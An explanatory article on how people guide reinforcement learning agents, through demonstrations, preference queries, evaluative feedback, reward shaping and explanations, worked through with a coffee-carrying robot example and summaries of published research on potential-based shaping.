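# Ways humans direct reinforcement learning agents: preference queries, reward shaping and explanations

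## How a reinforcement learning agent learns, and where a person can step in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a score for the result, and over many attempts shifts toward the actions that bring the highest total score. Nobody has to tell it the right move in advance. Programs have learned to play board games and video games and to control robots this way, and chatbot companies use a version that relies on people's judgements of the chatbot's answers.

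Before learning begins, a specialist decides what the program can perceive, which actions it can take and what earns reward. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that the usual picture of an agent learning alone hides how much the specialist decides. During learning, a person can still add rewards, approve or disapprove of actions, demonstrate the task, take control, or answer questions about which behaviour is better. Whoever does any of this is the trainer, whether a robotics engineer or someone who has just bought a household robot.

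### The learning loop

The learner, called the agent, is a program or a robot controlled by one. At each step, the agent observes a state, which is a description of its current situation, and picks an action. Its surroundings then move to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number set by a rule called the reward function. A recorded sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory. The agent has to learn a policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A policy usually gives each possible action a probability, such as a 70% chance of going left in a particular state.

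Single rewards matter less than their sum. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, and designers often discount it so that later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes three steps later counts as 7.29. The choice of γ can change behaviour a lot. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor of three squares and a reward of 1 for leaving at the correct end. At γ = 0, only the square next to that exit has any value, because the agent ignores everything beyond its next reward. At γ = 1, an agent in the middle square has no reason to prefer walking toward the exit over walking away, since it can turn round and collect the same reward later. With a value such as 0.9, the agent takes the shortest path.

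### A cup, a table and a laptop

For example, a robot might have to carry a cup of coffee to a table. It earns 10 points for arriving and loses 1 for each step. It loses a further w for a step beside a laptop, because a spill there would be expensive. The robot can take a short route that passes the laptop once or a longer one that avoids it. The step penalty already favors shorter routes, so the example doesn't need discounting (γ = 1).

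| Route | Steps | Steps beside the laptop | Return | Return if w = 0 | Return if w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 1 | 6 − w | 6 | 1 |
| Long | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The laptop's owner would set w to 5 and prefers the long route. But the person who wrote the reward function forgot about the laptop, which is the same as setting w to 0, so the short route wins by 6 to 4. The two routes tie at w = 2. In general, a detour around the laptop is worth taking when it adds fewer than w steps.

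The cup example is a simplified version of a task that roboticists use. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulate a seven-jointed arm that carries a coffee cup over a cluttered table. Its reward is a weighted sum of features: distance to the laptop, height above the table, distance to a person, and how upright the cup stays. The cup example has only one such weight, w. The simulated table also holds an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, and the correct weight for each is zero.

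To choose between the routes the robot needs some estimate of what lies ahead. That is the job of the value function, written V(s): the return the agent expects from state s if it keeps to its policy. For a robot committed to the short route under the written reward, the value is 6 at the start, 7 after one step, then 8, then 9, because fewer costs remain. A second version, Q(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage:

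A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains V, Q and the advantage using chess. V is the value of a position for a player with fixed habits, Q is the value of making a particular move in that position, and the advantage is how much better that move is than the player's usual play.

If the robot tosses a coin at the start to pick its route, the start is worth 5 under the written reward, the average of 6 and 4. The short route therefore has an advantage of +1 and the long route −1. If the reward included the owner's w = 5, the start would be worth 2.5 and the advantages would be −1.5 for the short route and +1.5 for the long route, so omitting that one term reverses the sign of the signal the robot learns from.

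### How experience changes the policy

One family of algorithms adjusts the policy itself. After a run, these algorithms make actions that turned out better than the policy's average more probable and those that turned out worse less probable, by an amount that grows with the size of the advantage. The coin-tossing robot, trained on the written reward, will take the short route more and more often until it hardly ever takes the other.

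Another family learns the values and lets the policy follow from them. The best-known member is Q-learning, which Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, write as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In this update, r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent has landed in, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The bracketed term is the error, meaning the new estimate of the step's value minus the old one. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error to correct at once. The policy then usually picks the action with the highest Q, but occasionally picks one at random so that the agent keeps exploring.

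Suppose every estimate starts at 0, α is 0.5, and the robot happens to reach the table by the short route. Its last step brings a reward of 10 − 1 = 9, so the estimate for that step rises from 0 to 4.5. The three earlier steps each bring −1, so their estimates fall to −0.5. If the robot takes the same route again, the third step leads to a state where the best action has an estimate of 4.5. The third step's new target is therefore −1 + 4.5 = 3.5, and its estimate rises from −0.5 to 1.5. The effect of the 10 has moved back by one step. It takes more runs to reach the first step, and many more before the four estimates settle near 6, 7, 8 and 9.

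### Two reasons to bring in a person

That arithmetic depends on the robot reaching the table at least once. Until it does, every step brings the same −1, so the robot can't tell from the reward which direction is better. If it picks at random among four directions, it will follow a particular four-step route about once in 256 tries, and a particular twenty-step route about once in a trillion. Murphy distinguishes this problem, called sparse reward, from that of a wrong reward, because a reward function can be correct and still be hopeless to learn from. A person who knows roughly where the table is can save the robot most of that wandering.

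The laptop is a different kind of problem, because the robot lacks part of the goal. It learns the short route quickly and well, and anything that speeds up its learning will only get it past the laptop sooner. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that in many real problems, writing down a valid reward function is as hard as solving the task, and that for matters of taste there may be no true reward function.

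Metz and colleagues also see two bodies of research here. One uses human guidance to speed up learning when rewards are sparse or the agent is stuck. The other, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts from an environment that supplies no reward function. Their methods overlap heavily, but they define success differently. When a person is only speeding up learning, the written reward still measures success, so one can switch the help off, measure the return, and see whether the agent got there faster. Good help doesn't change the final policy. When a person is conveying a goal, the input is supposed to change the final policy, and a higher score on the written reward may be a bad sign. For example, the cup robot's score should drop from 6 to 4 once it has learned about the laptop.

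The effect of a mistake also depends on what the person was telling the robot. A wrong message about what the owner wants gives the robot the wrong goal, whereas a bad hint about where the table is wastes time, provided the written reward still determines what the robot finally learns to do. Not every method ensures this.

People still leave out features when they teach a robot instead of writing a formula. Merker and colleagues note that working memory is limited, so someone teaching a robot will attend closely to some features of the task and neglect others. A person guiding the arm might concentrate on keeping the cup upright and not notice that the arm is passing over the laptop. One remedy is for the robot to detect that a feature is missing. The robot in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) estimates how confident it can be that its current features explain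 what the person does. If that confidence falls below a threshold, it asks the person to teach it a new feature. One feature in the tests was closeness to a laptop, which is zero beyond 30 centimetres and rises as the robot's hand comes nearer.

### Where a person can act

A person can intervene at several points in this loop, most obviously by changing the reward. The owner can subtract 5 for the step beside the laptop, which corrects the goal, or add a small bonus for each step toward the table, which is meant only to speed up learning. The robot receives both as changes to a single reward number, so it can't distinguish one kind from the other.

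A person can also step in when the algorithm updates the policy. If the owner calls out "bad" as the cup passes the laptop, the algorithm can use that verdict to score the action instead of its own estimate of the advantage. The owner can intervene in the choice of action too, by steering the arm away while the robot is moving or by ruling the step out.

A person can also supply data for the agent to learn from by carrying out the task and providing the recording. Takeovers supply data too. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a takeover affects where the robot gathers experience, which action it executes at that moment, and how the resulting record influences later learning. HIL-SERL, one of the systems in its survey, stores the corrected steps both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience.

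A person can also answer a question from the robot, which shows both routes and asks which is better. If the owner reliably picks the route with the higher return, the robot can conclude from the answer "the long one" that w is more than 2, but not that w is 5. It therefore still can't tell whether a detour of four extra steps would be worth it. To find out, it has to ask about a different pair of routes.

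Finally, a person's teaching depends on how well they understand the agent. An owner who sees the robot brush past the laptop may blame clumsy steering and demonstrate smoother movements. If the robot can report that nothing in its reward concerns the laptop, the owner knows what to teach. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a test of this idea in which participants gave three demonstrations for each task, either with no further context, after watching the robot's behaviour, or after an explanation of which features it had not learned properly. Metz and colleagues likewise treat teaching as a two-way exchange, in which people give the agent feedback and receive explanations from it.

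Other authors divide the loop differently. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) borrows a scheme from Najar and Chetouani that classifies advice by where it enters the loop. Reward shaping changes the reward, value shaping the value function, policy shaping the policy, and decision biasing the choice of action at the moment it is made. The scheme excludes demonstrations because Najar and Chetouani define advice as something a teacher can communicate without performing the task.

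### Direct and indirect input

Human input at these points is either *direct* or *indirect*. The algorithm uses direct input in the policy's update, or as actions for the policy to copy. Indirect input changes the policy only by first changing a reward function, a model of the reward learned from people, or a person's understanding.

The owner's "bad" beside the laptop can change the robot's policy directly or correct its estimate of the reward. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method called Advise that takes the direct approach. It counts "right" and "wrong" separately for each action in each state, uses the counts to estimate the policy the trainer has in mind, and multiplies that policy's probabilities by the agent's own. The short route immediately becomes less likely. In the indirect approach, the robot treats "bad" as evidence about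 w, raises its estimate of w, and works out its route again from the corrected reward.

*Active Query Selection* reports that many researchers consider direct input more effective because it acts on the policy immediately. But a policy learned this way may not suit a changed kitchen. Suppose someone moves the laptop onto the long route. If the robot's description of its state covers only its own position, the old tallies will still steer it away from the short route, even though that route is now the safe one. A robot that has learned w = 5 can adapt, because the penalty moves with the laptop. It can also use the same number to decide how long a detour to accept in a kitchen it has never seen, though any error in w will carry over to every kitchen. Direct input also requires more knowledge from the trainer. Retzlaff and colleagues point out that methods which modify the policy can do without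 a well-formulated reward, but assume a trainer who knows a nearly optimal way to do the task.

The terms describe the path the input takes, and different paths can sometimes have the same effect. Murphy cites a proof that, for agents that store their values in a table, one class of extra rewards is equivalent to starting with a different initial guess for the value function. Explanations take the longest path because they change what the owner does next, without changing the robot itself. The owner's next act, perhaps a demonstration that stays well away from the laptop, then affects the policy directly or indirectly.

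## Choosing a method: who acts, what the person does, and how the input reaches the agent

The owner of the cup robot can choose from seven kinds of input. The last two rows of the table below cover explanations, either from the robot about what its reward leaves out or from the owner about why a route is bad, for instance because coffee ruins electronics.

| Input | Who starts the exchange | Who acts in the environment | What the person supplies | What it changes first | Direct or indirect | Skill the person needs |
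|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping rewards | Trainer, usually before learning | Agent | A rule for extra reward | The reward function | Indirect | Programming, and knowing what counts as progress |
| Evaluative feedback | Trainer, or an agent that asks for a rating | Agent | Approval, disapproval or a score | The policy, its values, or a reward | Either | Recognising a good action soon after it happens |
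| Demonstrations | Usually the trainer | Trainer, often by moving the robot | A whole trajectory | The policy, or a reward model | Either | Doing the task |
| Interventions | Usually the trainer | Agent, then trainer | A takeover or a corrected action | The action at that moment | Either | Spotting trouble in time and knowing a better action |
| Preference queries | Agent | Agent | A choice between behaviours | A reward model | Usually indirect | Telling which behaviour is better |
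| Explanations from the agent | Either | Agent | Nothing, until the person responds | The person's understanding | Indirect | Interpreting the explanation and acting on it |
| Explanations from the trainer | Usually the trainer | Agent | A rule, a reason or a relevant feature | The policy, its values, or a reward | Either | Putting the rule in terms the agent can use |

Who starts the exchange affects what silence means. If a robot asks its owner to compare two routes it has picked, no answer probably means that nobody was there. If the owner can speak up at any time and doesn't, the silence may mean agreement. Metz and colleagues similarly argue that people who press a chatbot's optional thumbs-up button probably feel strongly, so a press should count differently from an answer to a direct question.

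### Inputs that are hard to place

A shaping reward is an indirect input, even though it enters every update the agent makes, because it reaches the algorithm only as part of the total reward. A robot that earns an extra point for each step toward the table is never told to go there, so it has to try such a step to discover that it earns the extra point.

Designers can add evaluative feedback, such as a trainer's "good", to the reward, the Q-values or the policy, and the trainer may not know which. Feedback added to the reward is indirect. Feedback added to the Q-values counts as direct here, since an agent that always picks the action with the highest Q-value changes its policy as soon as those values change. Najar and Chetouani argue that designers could reuse most of these algorithms for instructions, so the kind of input doesn't determine how it reaches the agent.

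An intervention teaches the robot the owner's goal only if the algorithm copies the owner's actions (direct) or treats the takeover as evidence about the reward (indirect). Otherwise, it changes what the robot experiences and fits neither label. Suppose the owner repeatedly steers the robot around the laptop, but the robot learns only from its written reward, which has no laptop term. The short route still scores higher, so the takeovers would only strengthen the robot's estimate that the detour is worse.

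The answer to a preference query normally goes into a reward model, so this kind of input is indirect. The table includes the word "usually" because some methods skip the reward and compute a policy that agrees with the answers, as *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) points out.

An explanation from the agent affects the policy only when the person responds through one of the other inputs in the table. *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning*, by Xiao, Wang and colleagues, tabulates how explanations combine with other inputs. They can help a person see what an agent learned from a demonstration, or why it is asking a particular question.

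### Reading every input as a choice

Most of these inputs can serve as evidence about the reward, so a robot needs some way to interpret them. Jeon and colleagues propose a single rule for all of them, which they call reward-rational choice. Whatever the person does, the robot treats it as a noisy choice from a set of options, with better options more likely. For each kind of input, a designer has to specify what the options were and what robot behaviour each option stands for. The probability that the person chooses option c is then

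P(c) = exp(β G(c)) / Σ exp(β G(c′))

G(c) is the return of the behaviour that c stands for, under the reward function the robot is considering, and the sum runs over all the options c′. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes to pick the best option almost every time. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from the idea that people settle for good enough. They fix how far the person falls short of the best return on average and otherwise assume as little as possible about the person's choices, which gives this distribution.

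Suppose β is 1 and the cup robot assigns a 50% probability each to 0 and 5 as values of w, the penalty for a step beside the laptop. It shows the owner both routes, and the owner picks the long one. If w is 5, the long route returns 4 and the short one 1, and the formula gives this choice a probability of 95%. If w is 0, the returns are 4 and 6, and the probability is 12%. By Bayes' rule, the robot should now assign a probability of 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.12), or about 89%, to w being 5.

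For a **comparison**, the options are the two routes on the screen. If the owner is perfectly reliable, the chosen route must be at least as good as the other, which again gives a lower limit of 2 for w. The agent learns nothing from the answer about how much the owner wants the coffee delivered, because both routes end at the table.

For a **demonstration**, the options are all the trajectories the owner could have carried out, including leaving the cup where it is, for a return of 0. If the owner demonstrates the long route, w must again be at least 2, but arriving must also be worth at least 6 points, or the owner would not have taken the six steps. If an eight-step route would also have avoided a fork, the owner's choice not to take it shows that passing the fork loses at most 2 points. One demonstration can rule out far more reward functions than one comparison, but nobody lists the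 options, and there are usually so many that algorithms have to approximate the sum over them.

A **correction** is harder to treat as a choice, because a push on a robot's arm isn't a trajectory and has no return. Jeon and colleagues treat it as a choice among all the pushes the person could have made at that moment. The robot turns each push into a full trajectory by smoothly bending its planned path through the point the arm was pushed to, keeping the start and end fixed. It can then compare the person's push with a harder one, a weaker one, or one in another direction. Since every bent path ends at the same place, a correction gives no information about the value of getting there.

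The same method works for language, where the options are all the sentences the owner might have used. Taken literally, "Don't pass the laptop" allows the robot to stand still, but an owner who wanted that would have said "stay there".

It even works for a written reward function. In a kitchen with no laptop, w = 0 and w = 5 produce identical behaviour, so a reward written for that kitchen with no laptop term gives the robot no evidence about laptops. The robot should stay unsure about w instead of concluding that w = 0.

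Since each input becomes a probability, the robot can combine different kinds by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind, as long as the choices are independent given the reward. The robot can also learn from which kind of input a person chooses. An owner who hits the off switch when they could have nudged the robot presumably saw a problem that a nudge couldn't fix.

### Where the choice model misdescribes people

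The robot has to guess the option set, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead it to a worse reward. In their treatment of the off switch, the options are to press the switch or do nothing, and pressing it stands for a trajectory in which the robot stays where it stopped. Suppose w is 5, and the owner switches the robot off one step into the short route in order to carry the cup around by hand, an option missing from the robot's set. Stopping there returns −1, if standing still has no penalty, and carrying on returns 6 − w, so a robot that assumes a reliable owner concludes that w is at least 7. It will now accept a six-step detour that the owner would think absurd.

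Approval has a similar problem if the robot simply treats "good" as a reward of +1. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish according to whether the robot did better or worse than they expected, so in their model "bad" stands for the trajectory the person expected to see. An owner who expected the long route says "bad" to the short one, while an owner who expected the robot to drop the cup might say "good" to it. The model can account for both responses only if the robot can work out what each owner expected.

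Najar and Chetouani report that when people can only give approval, they also use it to steer the agent's next action, but the algorithm treats it as feedback on the last one. Learning improved significantly when experimenters gave people a separate way to guide the agent.

The formula also treats mistakes as random, and as more common when the options are close in value. Random mistakes average out over many answers, but consistent biases don't. Metz and colleagues collect several such biases from earlier research. People give more positive ratings than negative ones, favour outputs that are longer or look more expert, and judge things differently depending on the order in which they see them. If an owner always picks the smoother-looking video, each answer will reinforce the robot's wrong estimate of the reward. Xiao and colleagues describe a benchmark of simulated teachers who make mistakes,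 think short-term or skip questions. Algorithms that did well with perfectly rational teachers did much worse with these.

Despite these limitations, the choice model is probably the best available way to compare a push, a sentence and a demonstration on one scale. But according to the paper that introduced it, a robot with a bad enough model of the person may end up with a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

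### Published classifications

Metz and colleagues used a survey of 141 papers to identify nine dimensions along which feedback can vary. The table applies these dimensions to two things the cup robot's owner might do.

| Dimension | Possible values | Clicking on the long route when asked | Saying "keep drinks away from electronics" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Evaluate, instruct, describe, none | Evaluate | Describe |
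| Expression | Explicit, implicit | Explicit | Implicit |
| Engagement | Proactive, reactive | Reactive | Proactive |
| Relation to other targets | Absolute, relative | Relative | Absolute |
| Content | Instance, feature, meta-level | Instance | Feature |
| Target | Observed, hypothetical | Observed | Hypothetical |
| Time span | Step, segment, episode, entire behaviour | Episode | Entire behaviour |
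| Number of choices | Binary, discrete, infinite | Binary | Binary |
| Exclusivity | Single source, mixed | Single, if there is no written reward | Mixed |

In this scheme, "implicit" covers any input that software must interpret before using it, so even a plainly spoken rule counts as implicit. "Meta-level" feedback is information about the trainer, such as "I can't see small objects well". The robot can use it to judge how far to trust the trainer's other answers.

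Metz and colleagues propose seven measures of quality. Two concern the person: how much the feedback lets them express, and how easy it is to give. Two concern the interface: whether the system can identify what it has measured and how uncertain that measurement is, and how far the feedback depends on context. The other three are consistency, freedom from bias, and how much the feedback teaches the model. No type of input does well on all seven. Metz and colleagues expect comparisons to be the most consistent, because the person only has to choose between things on a screen. They expect demonstrations to vary more, because the person has to invent a trajectory from a vast range of possibilities. Demonstrations usually carry more information, though. Feedback can also be consistent and still biased, as when the owner always picks the smoother video.

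This is the most detailed of the classifications, but it covers only what people send to agents and leaves the explanations agents give people to separate research. None of its nine dimensions separates direct input from indirect, because it is based on the assumption that all feedback goes through a reward model.

Najar and Chetouani sort advice mainly by when it arrives. General advice, such as an if-then rule, can come before learning starts. Contextual advice depends on the current situation and is either guidance about the next action or feedback on the last one. They also order the inputs by how much control each gives the teacher, from an agent learning alone, through approval, correction, guidance and instructions, to demonstrations. More control means more work for the teacher. This ordering helps in deciding how much effort to ask of someone, but it omits the agent's explanations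 and includes comparisons only as a kind of evaluative feedback.

Retzlaff and colleagues divide the work by project phase instead: development, learning, evaluation and deployment. The phases form a cycle, because the team can return to retrain the agent or redefine the problem after a failed evaluation. Of these schemes, theirs best describes who the people are. Specialists define the problem, domain experts teach the agent and judge whether it is ready, and end users are affected by the result. In their running example, a robot that navigates through a forest, each group needs a different kind of explanation. The developers may want an exhaustive one that they can compare with earlier versions, while the person working beside the robot needs a quick one that won't distract from the job. But approval, action advice, preferences and demonstrations all fall into the learning phase, so the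 phases don't help anyone choose between them.

Xiao and colleagues use five categories: feedback, demonstrations, shared control, queries and explanations. These categories mix what the person supplies with who starts the exchange, so a robot that asks for a demonstration belongs in two of them. Xiao and colleagues recognise this overlap and treat the five as a spectrum of approaches that designers often combine.

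### Three questions about the person

Based on the comparison table, a simple way to choose a method is to start with what the person can do. If the person can give several kinds of input, those inputs can complement each other.

1. Can the person do the task with the agent's controls? If so, start with demonstrations, and let the person take over when the agent errs. Copying is enough if the agent will work in the same setting, but if the laptop may move, the agent should infer a reward. Someone with limited mobility may know exactly what they want and still be unable to move a robot's arm, and spoken instructions suit them better. In a fast-moving task it is the other way round, because there is no time to speak.

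2. Can the person only recognise the task done well? Use preference queries if the agent can show behaviours side by side, and evaluative feedback if the person is watching live. Each comparison conveys little, so expect to need many. Comparisons are also worth adding after demonstrations: in simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the better choice early on and comparisons were better for fine-tuning.

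3. Can the person write down part of the goal? Then they should write it, and the agent should treat it as incomplete. Jeon and colleagues did this with a robot arm that had to balance efficiency against its distances from a person and a table. The written weights worked in two training scenes, but so did many other weights that went wrong in two new ones. One improved trajectory and one comparison were enough to eliminate the bad weights. If the written goal is already right and the agent is merely slow to learn it, a shaping reward is the tool to use. A person who can state a rule but not a formula can explain it in words.

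If the person can't answer because they don't understand the agent's behaviour, they need an explanation from the agent before they try to teach it.

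## Writing extra rewards that speed up learning

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An untrained agent falls over long before reaching the goal, so they added a shaping reward for moving toward it, but no penalty for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it could earn the reward on part of each lap and ride the rest without being penalised.

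In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a penalty of 1 per step and a bonus of 3. Suppose the cup robot's designer uses the same numbers, adding 3 points for every step that brings the robot nearer to the table. A step nearer now earns 3 − 1 = 2 and a step back loses 1, so each back-and-forth pair earns 1. Delivering the coffee by the short route earns 6 + 12 = 18, but pacing for 100 steps before delivering it earns 68. The robot can always earn more by pacing longer, so it should never deliver the coffee.

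Discounting limits how much the robot can earn by pacing, but the limit may be too high to stop it. At γ = 0.99, pacing forever is worth about 51 and going straight to the table about 18, so the robot paces. At γ = 0.9, the values are about 6 and 14, and the robot delivers the coffee. A designer who tested the bonus only at γ = 0.9 would miss the problem.

### Paying for the change in a score

The obvious repair is to charge 3 points for each step back. Klassen's slides explain a 1999 paper of the same title, in which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential at each step:

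F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent then learns from r + F instead of r. The theorem is that, for any Φ, the same policies are best under r + F as under r.

The proof adds up the bonuses over a run that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, discounting each one like any other reward:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a run ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent can't influence where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the policies keep their order. As Klassen points out, a nearly best policy therefore stays nearly best.

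For the cup robot, let Φ be minus the number of steps remaining to the table by the shortest way, with γ = 1.

| What the robot does | Potential along the way | Sum of bonuses | Written return | Return with bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | −4, −3, −2, −1, 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Long route | −4, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| One step forward, one back, then the short route | −4, −3, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

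Both routes gain 4 bonus points, so the short one still scores 2 points higher. Pacing back and forth earns no net bonus and loses 2 points in step penalties for each pair of steps.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any bonus which is not the discounted difference of some potential will lead the agent to a worse policy in some task. An extra penalty of 1 per step is an example. It isn't potential-based, because a step out and back loses 2 extra points instead of none. If the laptop doesn't matter, the penalty is harmless, since the short route is still better, returning 2 against the long route's −2. But if a step beside the laptop loses 3 points, the long route should be better, returning 4 against the short route's 3. With the penalty, the long route returns −2 and the short one −1, so the agent learns to take the short route. The potential form is therefore the only safe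 one for a designer who knows nothing about the task's rewards or how the environment responds. A designer who does know them has more freedom, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve a given task's best policies.

### Where the speed comes from

The bonus changes neither the ranking of policies nor the advantages, so it may seem odd that it can help. Klassen shows that V(s) and Q(s, a) both fall by Φ(s), whatever the policy, so the difference between them stays the same. The robot that tosses a coin to choose its route still has an advantage of +1 for the short route and −1 for the long one.

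The bonus helps the robot learn the right direction sooner. Suppose it uses Q-learning with every estimate starting at 0 and a learning rate of 0.5. Without the bonus, a step toward the table and a step away both earn a reward of −1, so both estimates fall to −0.5. With the bonus, the step toward the table earns 0 and the step away earns −2, so the estimates become 0 and −1. The robot now prefers the right direction after trying each once, before reaching the table.

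Potential-based bonuses are the extra rewards mentioned earlier that have the same effect as changing the initial value estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that the equivalent initial estimates are the potential itself. Suppose the cup robot starts with an estimate of −4 for every action at the start, −3 one step nearer the table, and so on. A step toward the table then leaves its estimate unchanged, and a step away lowers it by 1, as before. The robot can still correct these initial estimates through experience.

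The best guess would be the true value of each state under the best policy. Every best action would then have a shaped value of zero and every mistake a negative one, so the agent would only have to look one step ahead. A designer who knew those values wouldn't need to train anything, but rough versions are often easy to write. In one test, Ng and colleagues used a grid in which each move succeeded 80% of the time, so they estimated each state's value as the negative of its distance to the goal divided by 0.8. For an agent that balances a pole on a cart, course slides from Brown University (2024) suggest a score that falls as the pole leans, so the agent learns that leaning is bad without having to trace each crash back to its cause.

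The same guarantee means that safe shaping can't teach the robot to avoid the laptop. Suppose the owner lowers the potential of the square beside the laptop by 5. The robot loses 5 points on entering that square and gets them back on leaving it, so the short route still beats the detour by 10 points to 8. To make the robot take the detour, the owner has to subtract points for entering the square without giving them back, which changes the goal. Hints about how to reach the table can go in Φ, but anything the owner wants for its own sake belongs in the task reward, because the robot will eventually learn to ignore it if it is only in Φ.

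### Conditions that are easy to break

The proof holds only if the potential is zero wherever a run ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the final step gives 100 + 10γ for the first and 1,000γ for the second, so for any γ above about 0.1 the agent picks the state with no reward. Setting the final potential to zero solves the problem, because the last step then removes whatever potential the agent has accumulated. Leaving out the bonus on the final step doesn't solve it, because the potentials of the states just before the end could differ just as much.

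Papers differ on how to handle time limits. Grześ treats the state where a time limit stops a run as an end state, so its potential must be zero then, though it can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it in another run. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, leave the potential in place at the time limit and rely on discounting to shrink the leftover term. In their experiments γ was 0.99 and the limit was 324 steps, so that term was at most about 4% of the largest potential. With γ = 1, as in the cup example, discounting would not shrink it, so Grześ's rule is safer.

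Potentials can also change during training, for instance because a program keeps improving its estimate of how close each state is to the goal. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* give the formula for a potential that depends on time:

F = γ Φₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The agent has to subtract the same potential when it leaves a state that it was credited with on arrival. If the designer revises Φ in between and uses the new version for both terms, the sum no longer cancels. Many agents also store old steps and learn from them repeatedly, so when Φ changes, the stored bonuses are out of date. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, therefore recompute these bonuses after every update of the potential. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that two other features of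 modern systems can affect the guarantee: learning from the agent's own value estimates, and rescaling rewards during training. How fast a potential can change before it destabilises the learner is still an open question.

### The same best policy, but different learning

Even when its conditions hold, the theorem covers only the policy that perfect learning would eventually reach. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured what happens during learning. Their agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid divided by either a line of lava or a wall, each with a single gap. It saw only a small area in front of it and had no memory. They trained it with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, and ran each experimental condition ten times for three million steps.

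They compared a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal with one based on the length of the shortest walkable path, which they computed from a map the agent never saw. They also tried the bicycle bonus, which rewards the agent for getting closer to the goal but doesn't penalize it for moving away. In the table, average success is the success rate averaged over training, and early deaths are the share of runs through the grid that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

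| Task and view | Bonus | Average success | Training runs that never learned | Early deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | None | 0.56 | 1 of 10 | 23% |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | Straight line | 0.45 | 3 of 10 | 53% |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | Walkable path | 0.84 | 0 of 10 | 29% |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | Bicycle bonus | 0.00 | 10 of 10 | 8% |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | None | 0.44 | 2 of 10 | 19% |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | Straight line | 0.45 | 1 of 10 | 58% |
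| Lava, 5 × 5 | Walkable path | 0.79 | 0 of 10 | 43% |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | None | 0.94 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | Straight line | 0.82 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | Walkable path | 0.65 | 3 of 10 | – |

The bicycle bonus failed in all 20 training runs, ten with lava and ten with the wall, and the agents went in loops in almost every test. The straight-line potential used the same distances but restored the penalty for moving away. Agents trained with it learned the task in most runs, but did no better than agents with no bonus. Without a bonus, agents on the lava grid mainly struggled to find the gap. The walkable path goes through the gap, while a straight line to the goal often leads into the lava.

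The rule about end states causes the extra deaths. Suppose that spilling the coffee ends the run in the cup example. The potential starts at −4, so an immediate spill raises it to zero and earns a bonus of 4, whereas a step toward the table earns 1. Every complete run collects a total of 4, so spilling is never the best policy, but an agent early in training hasn't learned what rewards come later. Halfway across the lava grid, the straight-line potential gave a bonus of about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most about 0.12 for a good step. The extra deaths waste some time in a simulator, but on a real robot they could mean twice as many broken cups. Anyone training on hardware therefore needs a separate way to prevent accidents.

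The failures on the wall grid are harder to explain. When the potential is negative and γ is below 1, the formula gives a small bonus on every step, even for standing still. In the three training runs that failed, an agent that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal, so this bonus looked like the cause. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this by adding 1 to every potential except those of the end states, which turns the bonus into a small penalty. Two of ten runs still failed. They suspect that an agent with such a narrow view can't learn values that depend on its position on a map it never sees, but they haven't tested this.

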